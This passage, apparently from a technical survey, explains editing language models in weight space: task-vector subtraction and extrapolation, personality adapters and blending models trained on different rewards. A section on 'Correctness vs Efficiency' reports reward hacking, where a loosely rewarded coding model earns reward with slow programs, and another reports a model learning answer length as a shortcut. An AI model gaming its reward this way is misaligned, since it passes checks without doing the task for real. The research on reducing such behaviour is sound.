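The right-hand side is twice the part of the effect that has the same sign in both directions. An experimenter can estimate that part by testing λ and −λ. In Sun and colleagues' results, the original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness, adding the low-agreeableness vector gave 1.33, and subtracting it gave 3.60. The average of the last two scores is 1.78 below the original, while half the difference between them is 1.14. The part that lowered the score in both directions was larger than the part that changed sign. Some of the drop in both directions may come from the questionnaire, which left little room for scores above 4.24.

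General quality is especially likely to fall whether the trait is added or subtracted. Pretraining leaves the weights fairly close to a minimum of the loss on ordinary text, where the slope is small and the second-order term matters more. If the slope were exactly zero, halving λ would roughly halve the change in the trait but cut the damage to a quarter. Xu and colleagues fitted the decline in valid output separately for positive and negative λ, because the rates of decline can differ.

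Adding a task vector and subtracting it can affect perplexity by very different amounts. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained a toxic task vector for OPT-1.3B, an older language model from Meta. Adding the vector changed perplexity only from 12.5 to 12.4, but subtracting 0.6 of it raised perplexity to 16.6. On GPT-2 Small, by contrast, addition raised perplexity by 2.9 and subtraction by only 0.1.

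Subtraction can also push a model's accuracy on a task below chance, which goes further than removing the ability. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors from CLIP, an image classifier, and measured its accuracy on eight tasks. On handwritten digits, the largest version's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 2.7 percent, well below the 10 percent that guessing would give. To score that low, the edited model must still have carried information about which digit each image showed.

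Subtraction works less well on tasks the model already does well. Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on traffic signs by 49 points, and subtraction lowered it by 44. On a set of scenes such as churches and towers, fine-tuning added only 14 points and subtraction removed 18. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that τ gives a less clear direction when fine-tuning has little to improve. As an alternative, they propose returning to interpolation. They trained a copy of CLIP by gradient ascent, which ruined it, and then blended that copy with the original. Some of these blends lost the unwanted ability while keeping more general accuracy than the models made by subtraction.

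### Removing what the toxic and clean text have in common

Gao and colleagues designed Ethos to subtract only the toxic part of τ. They first fine-tune the original model on non-toxic comments from the same collection, which teaches it what online comments look like. They then split each weight matrix W of this second model into simple pieces by singular value decomposition:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

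Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and writes to one output direction, u, with strength s. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Gao and colleagues express the toxic task vector, τ, in these directions by calculating S = UᵀτV, where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions. Each entry of S measures how much toxic training changed the link between one input direction and one output direction.

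The next step sets every entry smaller than 3 percent of the largest to zero. If the entries were 1.00, 0.40, 0.02 and −0.01, only the first two would remain. This assumes that toxic training makes large changes where it teaches toxicity and small ones where it repeats general knowledge. Converting the remaining entries back gives a filtered vector, τ̃, and the final model is

θ₀ + τ_clean − 0.6τ̃_toxic

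The table shows results on OPT-1.3B, including versions that leave out either the filter or the vector for clean comments.

| Method | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5% | 0.222 | 12.52 |
| Plain subtraction | 1.0% | 0.037 | 16.65 |
| Subtraction with filter only | 1.5% | 0.045 | 16.60 |
| Subtraction with clean vector only | 1.0% | 0.020 | 12.68 |
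| Full Ethos | 0.0% | 0.014 | 12.59 |

The filter hardly helped on its own. Adding the clean vector removed about 96 percent of the rise in perplexity, and the filter then reduced it by another 0.09 points.

A simple decomposition of the two vectors explains why the clean one matters so much. Suppose both contain a shared part c, for the style of online comments, and the toxic one also contains a part t, for toxicity. Plain subtraction changes the model by −0.6c − 0.6t, which pushes it away from the shared style. Also adding the clean vector makes the change 0.4c − 0.6t. If the coefficient on the toxic vector were 1 instead of 0.6, c would cancel, leaving the contrast vector between the clean and toxic models. Ethos without its filter is therefore close to a contrast vector, and most of its benefit seems to come from the contrast.

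Other tests also give limited support for the filter. Gao and colleagues had no clean vector to add when they made GPT-Neo-1.3B forget passages from its training data. Plain subtraction cut the share of passages the model could reproduce exactly from 44.7 percent to 19.8 percent at λ = −0.5 and 3.8 percent at λ = −1. Filtered subtraction cut it to 20.8 and 4.4 percent, with almost the same perplexity. In a test of racial stereotypes on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, where 50 percent is neutral, the model chose the stereotype 60.5 percent of the time after filtered subtraction and 59.2 percent after plain subtraction.

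*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) compares the toxic vector with vectors from unrelated training instead of a clean counterpart. Plain subtraction had worked on GPT-2, but on Llama-2-7B it could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to later models. The researchers then removed the components that the toxic vector shared with seven task vectors taken from models trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting what was left reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

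A contrast vector cancels only what the two training runs have in common. If the toxic comments were mostly about politics and the clean ones about sport, the vector would include a change of subject as well as tone. It also helps to start both runs from the same weights and use the same training settings.

### Amplifying preference training

Extrapolation can also strengthen something that training has already improved. Developers usually teach a chat model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on example answers. They then train it further to give answers that people prefer. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, took the weights before and after preference training, θ₀ and θ₁, and continued along the same line:

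θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀), with λ above 1

They call this method ExPO. Their explanation is that preference training often stops early, partly because it penalises the model for moving far from θ₀. If answers were still improving when training stopped, another small step in the same direction should improve them further.

They tested ExPO on twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they tried λ from 1.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1 and chose the value whose answers scored highest with a preference model (also called a reward model). On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline. All twelve models won more often after extrapolation, by 4.4 percentage points on average. Correcting for GPT-4's preference for longer answers reduced the average gain to 2.1 points. The correction reduced InternLM2-20B's gain the most, from 10.1 points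 to 2.4. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning generally rose slightly, so extrapolation did little damage to other abilities.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a Mistral-based model, Zephyr-7B, on different amounts of preference data. The table gives its length-corrected win rate.

| Preference data used | Before extrapolation | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
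| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolating from a model trained on a fifth of the data produced a better model than training on all of it. But more data did not reliably give a better direction. As λ increased, the reward score rose to a peak and then fell, and the peak was lower for the model trained on 40 percent of the data than for the one trained on 20 percent. The 40 percent model's answers also grew much longer after only a small step. The preferred answers in the training data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 319 tokens against 277, and Zheng and colleagues think the model had learned length as a shortcut. Extrapolation amplifies such shortcuts along with the intended trait. Similarly, models trained with a higher learning rate or for more epochs started from better scores but gained less from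 extrapolation.

The results of extrapolation also depend on the choice of endpoints. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its instruction-tuned version made answers worse. Extrapolating between two instruction models built on different pretrained models produced a model that collapsed, as linear mode connectivity would suggest. Extrapolating between models that shared a pretrained model but were later trained separately brought no improvement. In that case, θ₁ may be better than θ₀ even though the best point lies between them, so moving past θ₁ makes the model worse. The blends of instruct and thinking models that did best at λ = 0.7 or 0.8 followed this pattern.

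Later researchers applied extrapolation to a single training run, using earlier weights to predict later ones. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program can check the model's answers. It reports that the weights move almost linearly during this training, and that extrapolating them can match ordinary training with less compute if the procedure periodically re-grounds the model. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) tracks the main direction of change in each weight matrix and reports that a straight line fits the movement along it with R² above 0.98 in most cases. Each extrapolated model still needs testing, because performance can peak and then fall even when the weights move in a straight line.

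### Extrapolating past both ends of a trade-off

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used a contrast vector to reduce a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in how training scores its answers. They used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same starting weights on the same programming problems. One model was trained with a strict reward that required a program to pass every test. The other was trained with a loose reward that ignored tests with large inputs, so slow programs could earn it too.

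Let λ = 0 be the loose model and λ = 1 the strict one. On hard problems, moving from 0 to 1 produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory and more that gave wrong answers, while the share of problems solved stayed almost the same. For a 32-billion-parameter model that could run Python while reasoning, both trends continued past the endpoints, and the share solved remained stable from λ = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, the share solved dropped because the model often ran out of tokens before finishing a valid answer. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

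Some programs that run out of time would have given a wrong answer if they had finished. To check for this, the researchers gave programs 100 times as long to run and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. Between 5 and 32 percent of the original time and memory failures turned out to be incorrect programs, but the trade-off remained.

Extrapolating to λ = 2 also made correct programs faster. On 141 problems that both the λ = 2 model and the strict model solved, the λ = 2 model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). The comparison leaves out problems that only one of them solved, so it doesn't count the extra wrong answers that come with a larger λ.

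The solve rate stayed stable, but which problems the models solved changed considerably with λ. The models solved 24 percent of the hard problems at every value of λ tested, 47 percent at only some values, and 29 percent at none. A developer who needs a model to keep particular abilities would therefore have to test those abilities directly.

### Signs that λ is too large

A trait score can improve because the text has become incoherent. Gradient ascent on GPT-2 Large produced no passages that counted as toxic, yet their average toxicity score was 0.45, more than seven times the original model's. This can happen if every passage gets a middling score, since a passage may count as toxic only above a threshold such as 0.8. On the two smaller GPT-2 models, gradient ascent damaged perplexity just as much, but the average toxicity score was 0.00. The same classifier therefore rated incoherent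 text as fairly toxic when it came from GPT-2 Large and harmless when it came from the smaller models.

Xu and colleagues made up a restaurant review that begins "food food wonderful ??? service", which a sentiment classifier could easily call positive. A judge can catch such cases by rating the trait, fluency and obedience to the prompt separately. The three ratings are then combined with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero, whereas the ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 is 1.33. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, a weight update and a steering vector scored almost the same for the trait, at 1.54 and 1.58 out of 2. On the combined score, the weight update fell to 1.13 while the steering vector stayed at 1.58.

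Perplexity on fixed text is a useful early warning of damage. An allowed increase of 0.5 points is stricter for GPT-2 Small, where it is 2 percent of the model's perplexity, than for GPT-2 Large, where it is 3 percent. A percentage limit would treat them more equally. Tests of knowledge, reasoning or code can catch damage that perplexity misses. For long answers, evaluators also need to count how many repeat themselves, break the required format or hit the token limit.

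Comparing a task vector with random vectors of the same length helps to separate a real change in the trait from general damage. Ilharco and colleagues plotted CLIP's accuracy on the task they wanted it to forget against its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition. As they subtracted more of the task vector, accuracy on the unwanted task initially fell faster than accuracy on ImageNet, whereas with random vectors the two fell at more similar rates. If a trait and general ability decline together, the subtraction is probably just damaging the model.

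Safe values of λ don't carry over from one experiment to another. With plain subtraction from OPT-1.3B, perplexity surged beyond λ = −0.5. The solve rate of the 32-billion-parameter coding model was still stable there, and the style blends on Llama-2-7B began to break down only near λ = −1 and 2. The vectors have different lengths and the models start from different points on the line, so each new vector has to be tested in small steps, with a separate limit for each direction.

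## Adjusting several traits or rewards at once

A developer who wants an assistant to be both warmer and more careful can add one task vector for each trait:

θ(λ₁, …, λₙ) = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ = θ₀ + Σλᵢτᵢ

For fully independent control, each coefficient must change its own trait and leave the others alone, whatever their settings. Real vectors have side effects, but a developer can correct for them if they are additive, so that two adjustments made together have the sum of their separate effects. Suppose tests of two vectors gave these results:

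| Vector added at λ = 1 | Change in warmth | Change in care |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Care | +0.5 | +1.0 |

If the effects are also linear, raising warmth by 1 point without changing care means solving two equations:

λ_warmth + 0.5λ_care = 1

0.2λ_warmth + λ_care = 0

The answer is λ_warmth = 1.11 and λ_care = −0.22. Without additivity, the developer has to test combinations of settings, and five traits with five settings each have 3,125 combinations, compared with 25 single-trait settings.

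Expanding any number z that the network calculates, as before, gives the condition for additivity. To second order, the effect of two vectors together is the effect of the first alone, plus the effect of the second alone, plus

λ₁λ₂ τ₁ᵀHτ₂

A trait can respond nonlinearly to λ even when the vectors' effects are additive, because the curvature along each vector's own direction is part of its separate effect. Only the interaction term breaks additivity. Halving both coefficients cuts this term to a quarter, so mild adjustments should combine more predictably than strong ones.

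Two vectors' effects can also add on one scoring scale but not on another. For example, if each vector alone raises a trait's log-odds from 0 to 2, it raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent. If the log-odds gains add, the two together raise the log-odds to 4. The probability then reaches 98 percent, not the 126 percent that adding the two probability gains would give.

### Weight disentanglement

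Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied how task vectors combine in CLIP image classifiers. They considered tasks with separate sets of inputs, such as handwritten digits and satellite photographs. A model has weight disentanglement if each vector changes its outputs only on that vector's own task. For an input x from task t, the other vectors then make no difference:

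f(x; θ₀ + Σλᵢτᵢ) = f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ)

On inputs that belong to none of the tasks, the model gives the same output as the original. Each vector's effect on its own task can still be nonlinear.

To measure how far a model departs from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and his co-authors define a disentanglement error for two vectors:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = Σₜ E[dist(f(x; θ₀ + λₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂))]

The sum covers both tasks, E is the average over a task's inputs, and dist is 1 if the two models give different answers and 0 if they agree. If adding the satellite vector changes 6 percent of the answers about digits, and adding the digit vector changes 9 percent of the answers about satellite photographs, the error is 0.15. The error only compares the combined model with the models that have one vector each, so a low error doesn't mean the answers are correct.

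Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mapped this error for coefficients from −3 to 3. It was low in a small region around the original weights and rose when both coefficients went above 1. Larger models had larger regions of low error. Pretraining was also essential. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model from random weights, it averaged 48.5 percent accuracy on single tasks, but adding all eight task vectors gave only 5.5 percent, about the same as guessing.

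This definition doesn't carry over directly to traits such as warmth and care, which don't have separate sets of inputs. A request for advice can call for both, so a developer instead needs the warmth vector to leave the care score unchanged on the same request. The error measure would also need a different definition of distance, since almost any edit changes some words in a long answer. Results for image classifiers are therefore only indirect evidence about traits.

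### Perpendicular vectors can still interfere

Researchers often check for interference by measuring how close task vectors are to perpendicular (orthogonal). Two tiny networks, each with weights w₁ and w₂ that start at zero, show why this is not enough. One vector adds 1 to w₁ and the other adds 1 to w₂, so the vectors are perpendicular.

- If the output is w₁ + w₂, both vectors raise it by 1. Their effects are additive but entangled, because they change the same quantity.
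- If the output is w₁ × w₂, neither vector has any effect alone, but together they raise it by 1. Their effects are not additive.

Two adapters may have a low cosine similarity even if they learned the same thing. An adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so early training mostly changes B and leaves A close to its random starting values. The update is then roughly proportional to GAᵀA, where G is the change that full fine-tuning would make. Multiplying by AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies in the few input directions that A spans. Two adapters with independent random A matrices therefore keep different parts of G, even if G is identical for both.

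*Mostly Reading* (2026) gives the expected similarity in that case as about r/d, where r is the adapter's rank and d is the number of inputs to the layer. At rank 64 with 4,096 inputs, two adapters trained on the same lesson could have a similarity of only 0.016. The researchers found an average similarity of 0.0066 across 11,175 pairs of adapters trained on documents. This was nearly four times the r/d value for those adapters, which suggests that training had moved their A matrices towards shared directions.

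Making adapters perpendicular doesn't necessarily separate their effects, either. Developers may merge adapters to draw a particular object in a particular style, for example. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Andi Zhang, Xuan Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps the outputs of such merged adapters strictly perpendicular. The method removed direct interference between the outputs but did not separate the concepts.

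Overlap between adapters can still do harm. In tests for *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, merged image classifiers became significantly less accurate as their adapters became less perpendicular. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) could explain both findings. It identifies a property of the model that produces both disentanglement and perpendicular weights. Perpendicular weights would then suggest that a model has this property but not guarantee it, although training that encouraged them improved task arithmetic in the paper's experiments.

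### Training vectors that interfere less

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reduced interference by changing how they trained the vectors. They fine-tuned a linearised (first-order) version of the model:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

This is called training in the tangent space. Because the linearised model has no interaction term, the effects of its vectors on the output add exactly. On the smallest CLIP model, average accuracy after adding eight vectors was 71.4 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 76.5 percent with tangent-space training. However, the finished model must also run in linearised form, which takes two to three times as long.

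They also put ordinary task vectors into the linearised model, and average accuracy fell to 57.1 percent. Adding ordinary vectors therefore works partly because of nonlinear effects. This agrees with Kunda and colleagues' finding that weight blends can work well even when the first-order version does badly.

Linearity makes effects add up, but it doesn't keep each vector to its own task. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, point out that this needs a further condition:

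τₜ·∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x from another task

Checking it directly would require data from every other task during training. Their method, TaLoS, instead looks for weights that have little effect on any task:

1. Run the original model on examples from one task and measure how strongly each weight affects the probabilities of its answers.
2. Rank the weights from least to most sensitive.
3. Fine-tune only the least sensitive ones, usually between 1 and 10 percent of the total, and freeze the rest.

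The method relies on the same weights being insensitive across tasks. To test this, the researchers used data from one task to find the least sensitive 10 percent of weights and removed them. The model kept its accuracy on the other tasks as well.

The table compares the three kinds of training on an image model and a language model. "Share kept" is the combined model's accuracy relative to that of models trained on each task separately.

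| Training method | CLIP ViT-B/32: accuracy | CLIP ViT-B/32: share kept | T5-Large: accuracy | T5-Large: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.3% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 85.3% |
| Linearised model | 76.7% | 85.9% | 69.4% | 79.0% |
| TaLoS | 79.7% | 90.7% | 79.1% | 90.6% |

Linearised training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the language model, T5-Large. Iurada and colleagues found that language tasks already interfered with each other less than image tasks did, so there was less to gain. TaLoS improved both models and trained T5-Large about twice as fast as ordinary fine-tuning, with less than half the memory.

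TaLoS can't remove interference completely. Its upper limit on interference reaches zero only if training changes no weights, or only weights that have no effect. The researchers tested it on tasks with right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how well it would separate two traits in the same piece of writing.

### Ten personality adapters

Luke Baines and colleagues directly tested combining traits in *Persona Cartography* (July 2026). They trained one adapter to amplify and another to suppress each of the Big Five (OCEAN) traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They experimented on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3. They ran the full set of evaluations only on Llama and skipped some of the expensive judging on the others.

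Each adapter began with a constitution, a short first-person description of the desired character. It told the model to show a high or low level of one trait and not to vary on the other four. Training then had two stages:

1. A larger "teacher" model wrote a preferred answer that fitted the constitution and a rejected one that did not. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the adapter to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
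2. The model, now in character, wrote reflections about itself and conversations with itself. Further fine-tuning on these texts made the character more stable.

In the original version of this method, the rejected answers come from the model being trained. Baines and colleagues had the teacher write both answers, which reduced correlations between the traits and helped the amplifying and suppressing adapters move in opposite directions. This is probably because two answers by the same writer differ less in general style, so the adapter learns less about the teacher's habits and more about the trait. Using a different teacher model barely changed the adapters' behaviour.

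All ten adapters changed their own trait more than any other, but all had some side effects. As the researchers scaled the adapters up, the target traits rose or fell "largely monotonically", though not necessarily in proportion to λ. Inversion also worked. On Gemma-3-27B, the neuroticism amplifier at λ = −1 had a similar effect to the suppressor at λ = 1. The paired answers leave less general writing style in the vector to subtract, which may explain why inversion worked here but not for Sun and colleagues.

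The researchers tested two pairs of adapters on Llama. First, they suppressed conscientiousness and amplified extraversion at the same time. Each of these traits scored close to its value with its own adapter alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. They then varied the openness and neuroticism amplifiers together over a grid of positive and negative coefficients, and the two traits responded relatively independently.

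*Persona Cartography* describes these effects as "approximately" additive. The ceiling on the judge's scale limits what such a test can show. The openness score could rise by only 2 points, so two adjustments that each raised it by 1.5 could not raise it by 3 together, even if their effects on the writing were additive.

Combining more adapters eventually damaged the model. The researchers gave Llama five randomly scaled adapters, one for each trait, and measured its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the scales added up to less than about 2, the score dropped little. Above that, it was much more likely to fall, but not very predictably. Larger models lost much less.

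The sum of the scales doesn't fully determine how far the weights move, which may be one reason for the unpredictability. One adapter at a scale of 2 moves the weights two adapter lengths. Five adapters at 0.4 each have scales that also add up to 2, but if the adapters are perpendicular, they move the weights only 0.4 × √5, or 0.89 adapter lengths. If they point in similar directions, the distance is larger.

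The adapters also shared a component that was not specific to any one trait. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions along which a set of vectors varies, showed one direction that separated all ten adapters from the unmodified model. Baines and colleagues tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, but the adapters then lost their traits, so removing a shared component can be harmful.

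Some side effects may come from the choice of traits. The researchers also looked for traits that described Llama's own behaviour better than human personality categories do. They collected 2,500 conversations, had the model answer a 72-item questionnaire after each, and looked for groups of answers that varied together. This gave four traits: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They then trained one adapter to amplify initiative and another to suppress it, but the suppressing adapter was weak, and both reduced epistemic caution. The researchers also tested how the OCEAN adapters affect frustration, sycophancy and responses to harmful requests.

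### A larger test with 134 traits

An online project, Personality in weight space, repeated the experiment with many more traits. Its *Methods* page describes 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, made from a list of 140 trait words with the same two stages of training. The results come from the project's website and its *Post draft*, dated 8 September 2026. These are working documents that have not been peer reviewed, and the project has already corrected and withdrawn parts of them.

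The project applied factor analysis to the adapters' weights to find the main directions of personality. It then added each direction to the original model and generated answers to 24 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers on five scales from 1 to 7 without being told which model had produced them. In the table, "change" is the effect of moving the weights by about the length of one adapter, and "selectivity" is that change divided by the average change on the other four scales.

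| Direction | Scale that changed most | Change | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Imagination | Intellect | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The warmth direction changed agreeableness and little else, while the fearful withdrawal direction changed all five scales by similar amounts. In a separate comparison with *Persona Cartography*, the project amplified and suppressed each of the Big Five traits. The intended trait changed most in 8 of 10 cases with directions added to the weights, and in 7 of 10 with the first-stage adapters.

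Personality in weight space tested additivity with ten mixtures of the Big Five directions. Its *Behaviour* page reports that mixtures combined well when their parts reinforced each other, but not when their parts opposed each other. The deviation from the additive prediction was 0.53 of the predicted effect, so a predicted change of 2 points would typically be wrong by about 1. This deviation was about 2.5 times the judge's own noise. If noise and true deviation combine as independent errors, removing the noise lowers the deviation only to about 0.49 of the predicted effect.

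The failure of opposing mixtures may look worse than it is, depending on how the project averaged its results. Suppose two directions change a score by +1.0 and −0.8, so the predicted change for their mixture is 0.2. If the mixture misses that prediction by 0.2, the relative error is 100 percent. If the directions instead change the score by +1.0 and +0.8, the predicted change is 1.8, and the same miss is a relative error of only 11 percent.

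This result and the one from *Persona Cartography* may conflict less than they seem to. Baines and colleagues found close agreement on the two traits they were adjusting and poor predictability on the other three, while the project's judge scored all five. The project also used a smaller model. But *Persona Cartography* reports only that the effects of combining traits are approximately additive, and the project's estimate is large enough that a developer should test each combination.

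Adding adapters can also amplify what they have in common. *Post draft* reports that all the second-stage adapters share one direction, which makes the model speak in the first person as a character instead of giving advice. This direction accounts for 15 percent of each adapter's squared length, so the shared part is 0.39 times as long as the adapter. If five adapters are added at λ = 1, their shared parts point the same way and add up to 1.9 adapter lengths. Their other parts, if perpendicular to one another, add up to only 2.1. A side effect that is modest in one adapter could then be almost as large as all five traits together.

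The project has other weaknesses. About 59 percent of the answers stopped mid-sentence at a limit of 512 tokens, so the scores don't cover how those answers would have ended. An audit found that the unit used to scale the directions was half the length of an adapter, not the full length. The project also discarded and repeated earlier experiments because the model's explicit reasoning had been left on by mistake.

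*Personality in weight space* also compared the judge's scores with a 44-item questionnaire in which the models described themselves. Across 100 traits, the correlation was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. Even the unmodified model tended to agree with any statement, averaging 4.0 on a 5-point scale where 3 is neutral. Sun and colleagues tested combinations of five personality vectors with a questionnaire of the same length, so some of the irregularity they found may come from the questionnaire rather than the blending.

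### Blending models trained on different rewards

Developers who care about two qualities, such as completeness and accuracy, can train a language model on a weighted sum of two rewards:

(1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂

The weight μ has to be set before training, so each new value needs another training run. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed training one model on each reward, from the same starting weights, and then interpolating between the resulting models' weights. Two training runs then give a range of compromises, and the developer can choose λ afterwards.

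A good range of compromises should lie on the Pareto front, the set of models that can't improve on one reward without losing some of another. For example, suppose model A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for accuracy, model B scores 0.6 on both, and model C scores 0.5 on both. C is not on the front, because B beats it on both rewards. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so the choice between them depends on what the user wants.

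Rame and colleagues hypothesize that a blend scores at least as high on every reward as a straight line between the endpoints' scores would predict. They also hypothesize that the blends cover the Pareto front, the best compromises that the same training procedure could reach. Both hypotheses could hold even if a reward did not change steadily with λ.

They tested these blends on language models, image generators and simulated robots. The language model was LLaMA-7B with adapters. For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other accuracy. For three tasks, they compared the full range of blends with several models trained on mixed rewards. The table gives the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The rewards differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

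| Task | Blended models | Models trained on mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Blending was slightly worse on news, slightly better on Reddit posts and equal on captions. On captions, one reward changed linearly with λ and the other nonlinearly, though both were monotonic apart from random variation. Setting λ equal to the desired μ was close to the best choice.

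The image generator behaved differently. One endpoint was fine-tuned to score well on a reward model called ava, and the other on one called cafe. Blends with 10 or 20 percent of the cafe endpoint scored higher on ava than the ava endpoint, so the ava score rose and then fell as λ increased. This helps someone who wants both rewards, but it means λ doesn't work as a simple scale for the ava score.

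The language experiments also included an assistant built from four models, each trained on a different reward. All four rewards measured whether an answer was adequate, so the experiment is weak evidence about conflicting rewards. Like the blended writing styles, an equal blend of the four models includes only a fraction of each update (a quarter), so it stays closer to the starting weights than a model with five personality adapters added at full strength.

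### Why a blend can match training on mixed rewards

Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case, where each reward falls off quadratically around its best weights and both rewards curve along the same axes. For a single weight, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the best values for the two rewards, and let h₁ and h₂ measure how sharply each reward falls as the weight moves away from them. The best value for the mixed reward is

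((1 − μ)h₁θ₁ + μh₂θ₂) / ((1 − μ)h₁ + μh₂)

If h₁ and h₂ are equal for every weight, this is the blend with λ = μ. If h₂ is three times h₁ for every weight, the best model still lies on the line between the endpoints, but μ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.75. If the ratio varies from one weight to another, the best model lies off the line, so no value of λ produces it.

For example, take two weights, with endpoints at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first reward is four times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, and the other reward is the reverse:

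R₁ = −½(4w₁² + w₂²)

R₂ = −½((w₁ − 1)² + 4(w₂ − 1)²)

| Model | Weights | R₁ | R₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on R₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| Halfway blend | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Trained on both | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Trained on R₂ | (1, 1) | −2.5 | 0 | −1.25 |

The blend is a much better compromise than either endpoint, as the first hypothesis predicts, but training on both rewards does better still. Joint training can set each weight to suit the reward that depends on it most, while blending moves both weights together through a single λ. Halving the distance between the endpoints would cut the blend's shortfall to a quarter, so blending should work best when training moves the weights only a little.

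### When blends fall short

Mixed-reward training did better even in some of Rame and colleagues' own tests. In one, a simulated humanoid learned to walk either fast or cautiously, and a model trained on the average of the two rewards slightly outperformed the blends.

*LEMUR* (2026) describes a clearer failure with a simulated cheetah. One teacher weighted two goals at 0.6 and 0.4, and the other weighted them at 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers trained a control network for each teacher, starting from the same initial weights, but no blend of the two networks gave an adequate compromise. The teachers' priorities were quite similar, so conflicting goals are an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that the networks had not stayed in one linearly connected region. Juneja and colleagues also note that sharing initial weights doesn't guarantee linear mode connectivity.

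Merged language models can fall short near the ends of the range. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), researchers trained models with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, then tried to match new weights by either merging these models or picking the most suitable one. Merging came closest on average when both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores counted. But for a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, no merged model was as helpful as a model trained directly for that weight. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

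A better search can find good blends with fewer tests, but only if some coefficients reach the desired compromise. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) uses the scores of blends already tested to choose the next coefficients to try. *MAPES* (2026) avoids searching along the front by using signals from preference training to set how much each model's changes count.

Interference remains a problem when merging many models. In *From Parameter to Representation*, Jialin Wu, Jian Yang and colleagues (2026) report that adding task vectors for eight image tasks gave an average accuracy of 69.1 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for eight separate models. They noticed that much of the damage to the merged model's final activations looked like a rotation and rescaling. Their method calculates a matrix that maps those activations back towards the ones the separate models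 would produce, weighting each task by the user's preference. A more advanced merging method had reached 81.1 percent, and models with the correction reached 85.4 percent. A developer has to keep every original model available while calculating the correction, because it requires their activations.

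## Setting a trait to a requested strength

A user may ask for text with a formality score of 70, but a developer can only set the coefficient, λ, and needs measurements to find the value that produces that score.

### Why λ = 0.7 is not 70 percent of a trait

At λ = 0.7, the weights lie 70 percent of the way from one endpoint model to the other, but the trait's strength could be anywhere in its range. In Yang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B blends, for example, every answer already contained explicit thinking at λ = 0.7.

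A request for "70 percent" is also ambiguous. Suppose the informal endpoint scores 12 for formality and the formal one 88, on a scale from 0 to 100. Seventy percent of the way from the informal score to the formal one is 65, while a score of 70 is 76 percent of the way. Another user might want 70 percent of the answers to be formal and the rest informal. Each of these meanings may need a different coefficient, so the developer has to choose a definition before measuring anything.

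A coefficient also applies to only one pair of endpoints. If the developer trains the formal endpoint for longer, λ = 0.7 produces a different model.

### Calibrating the coefficient

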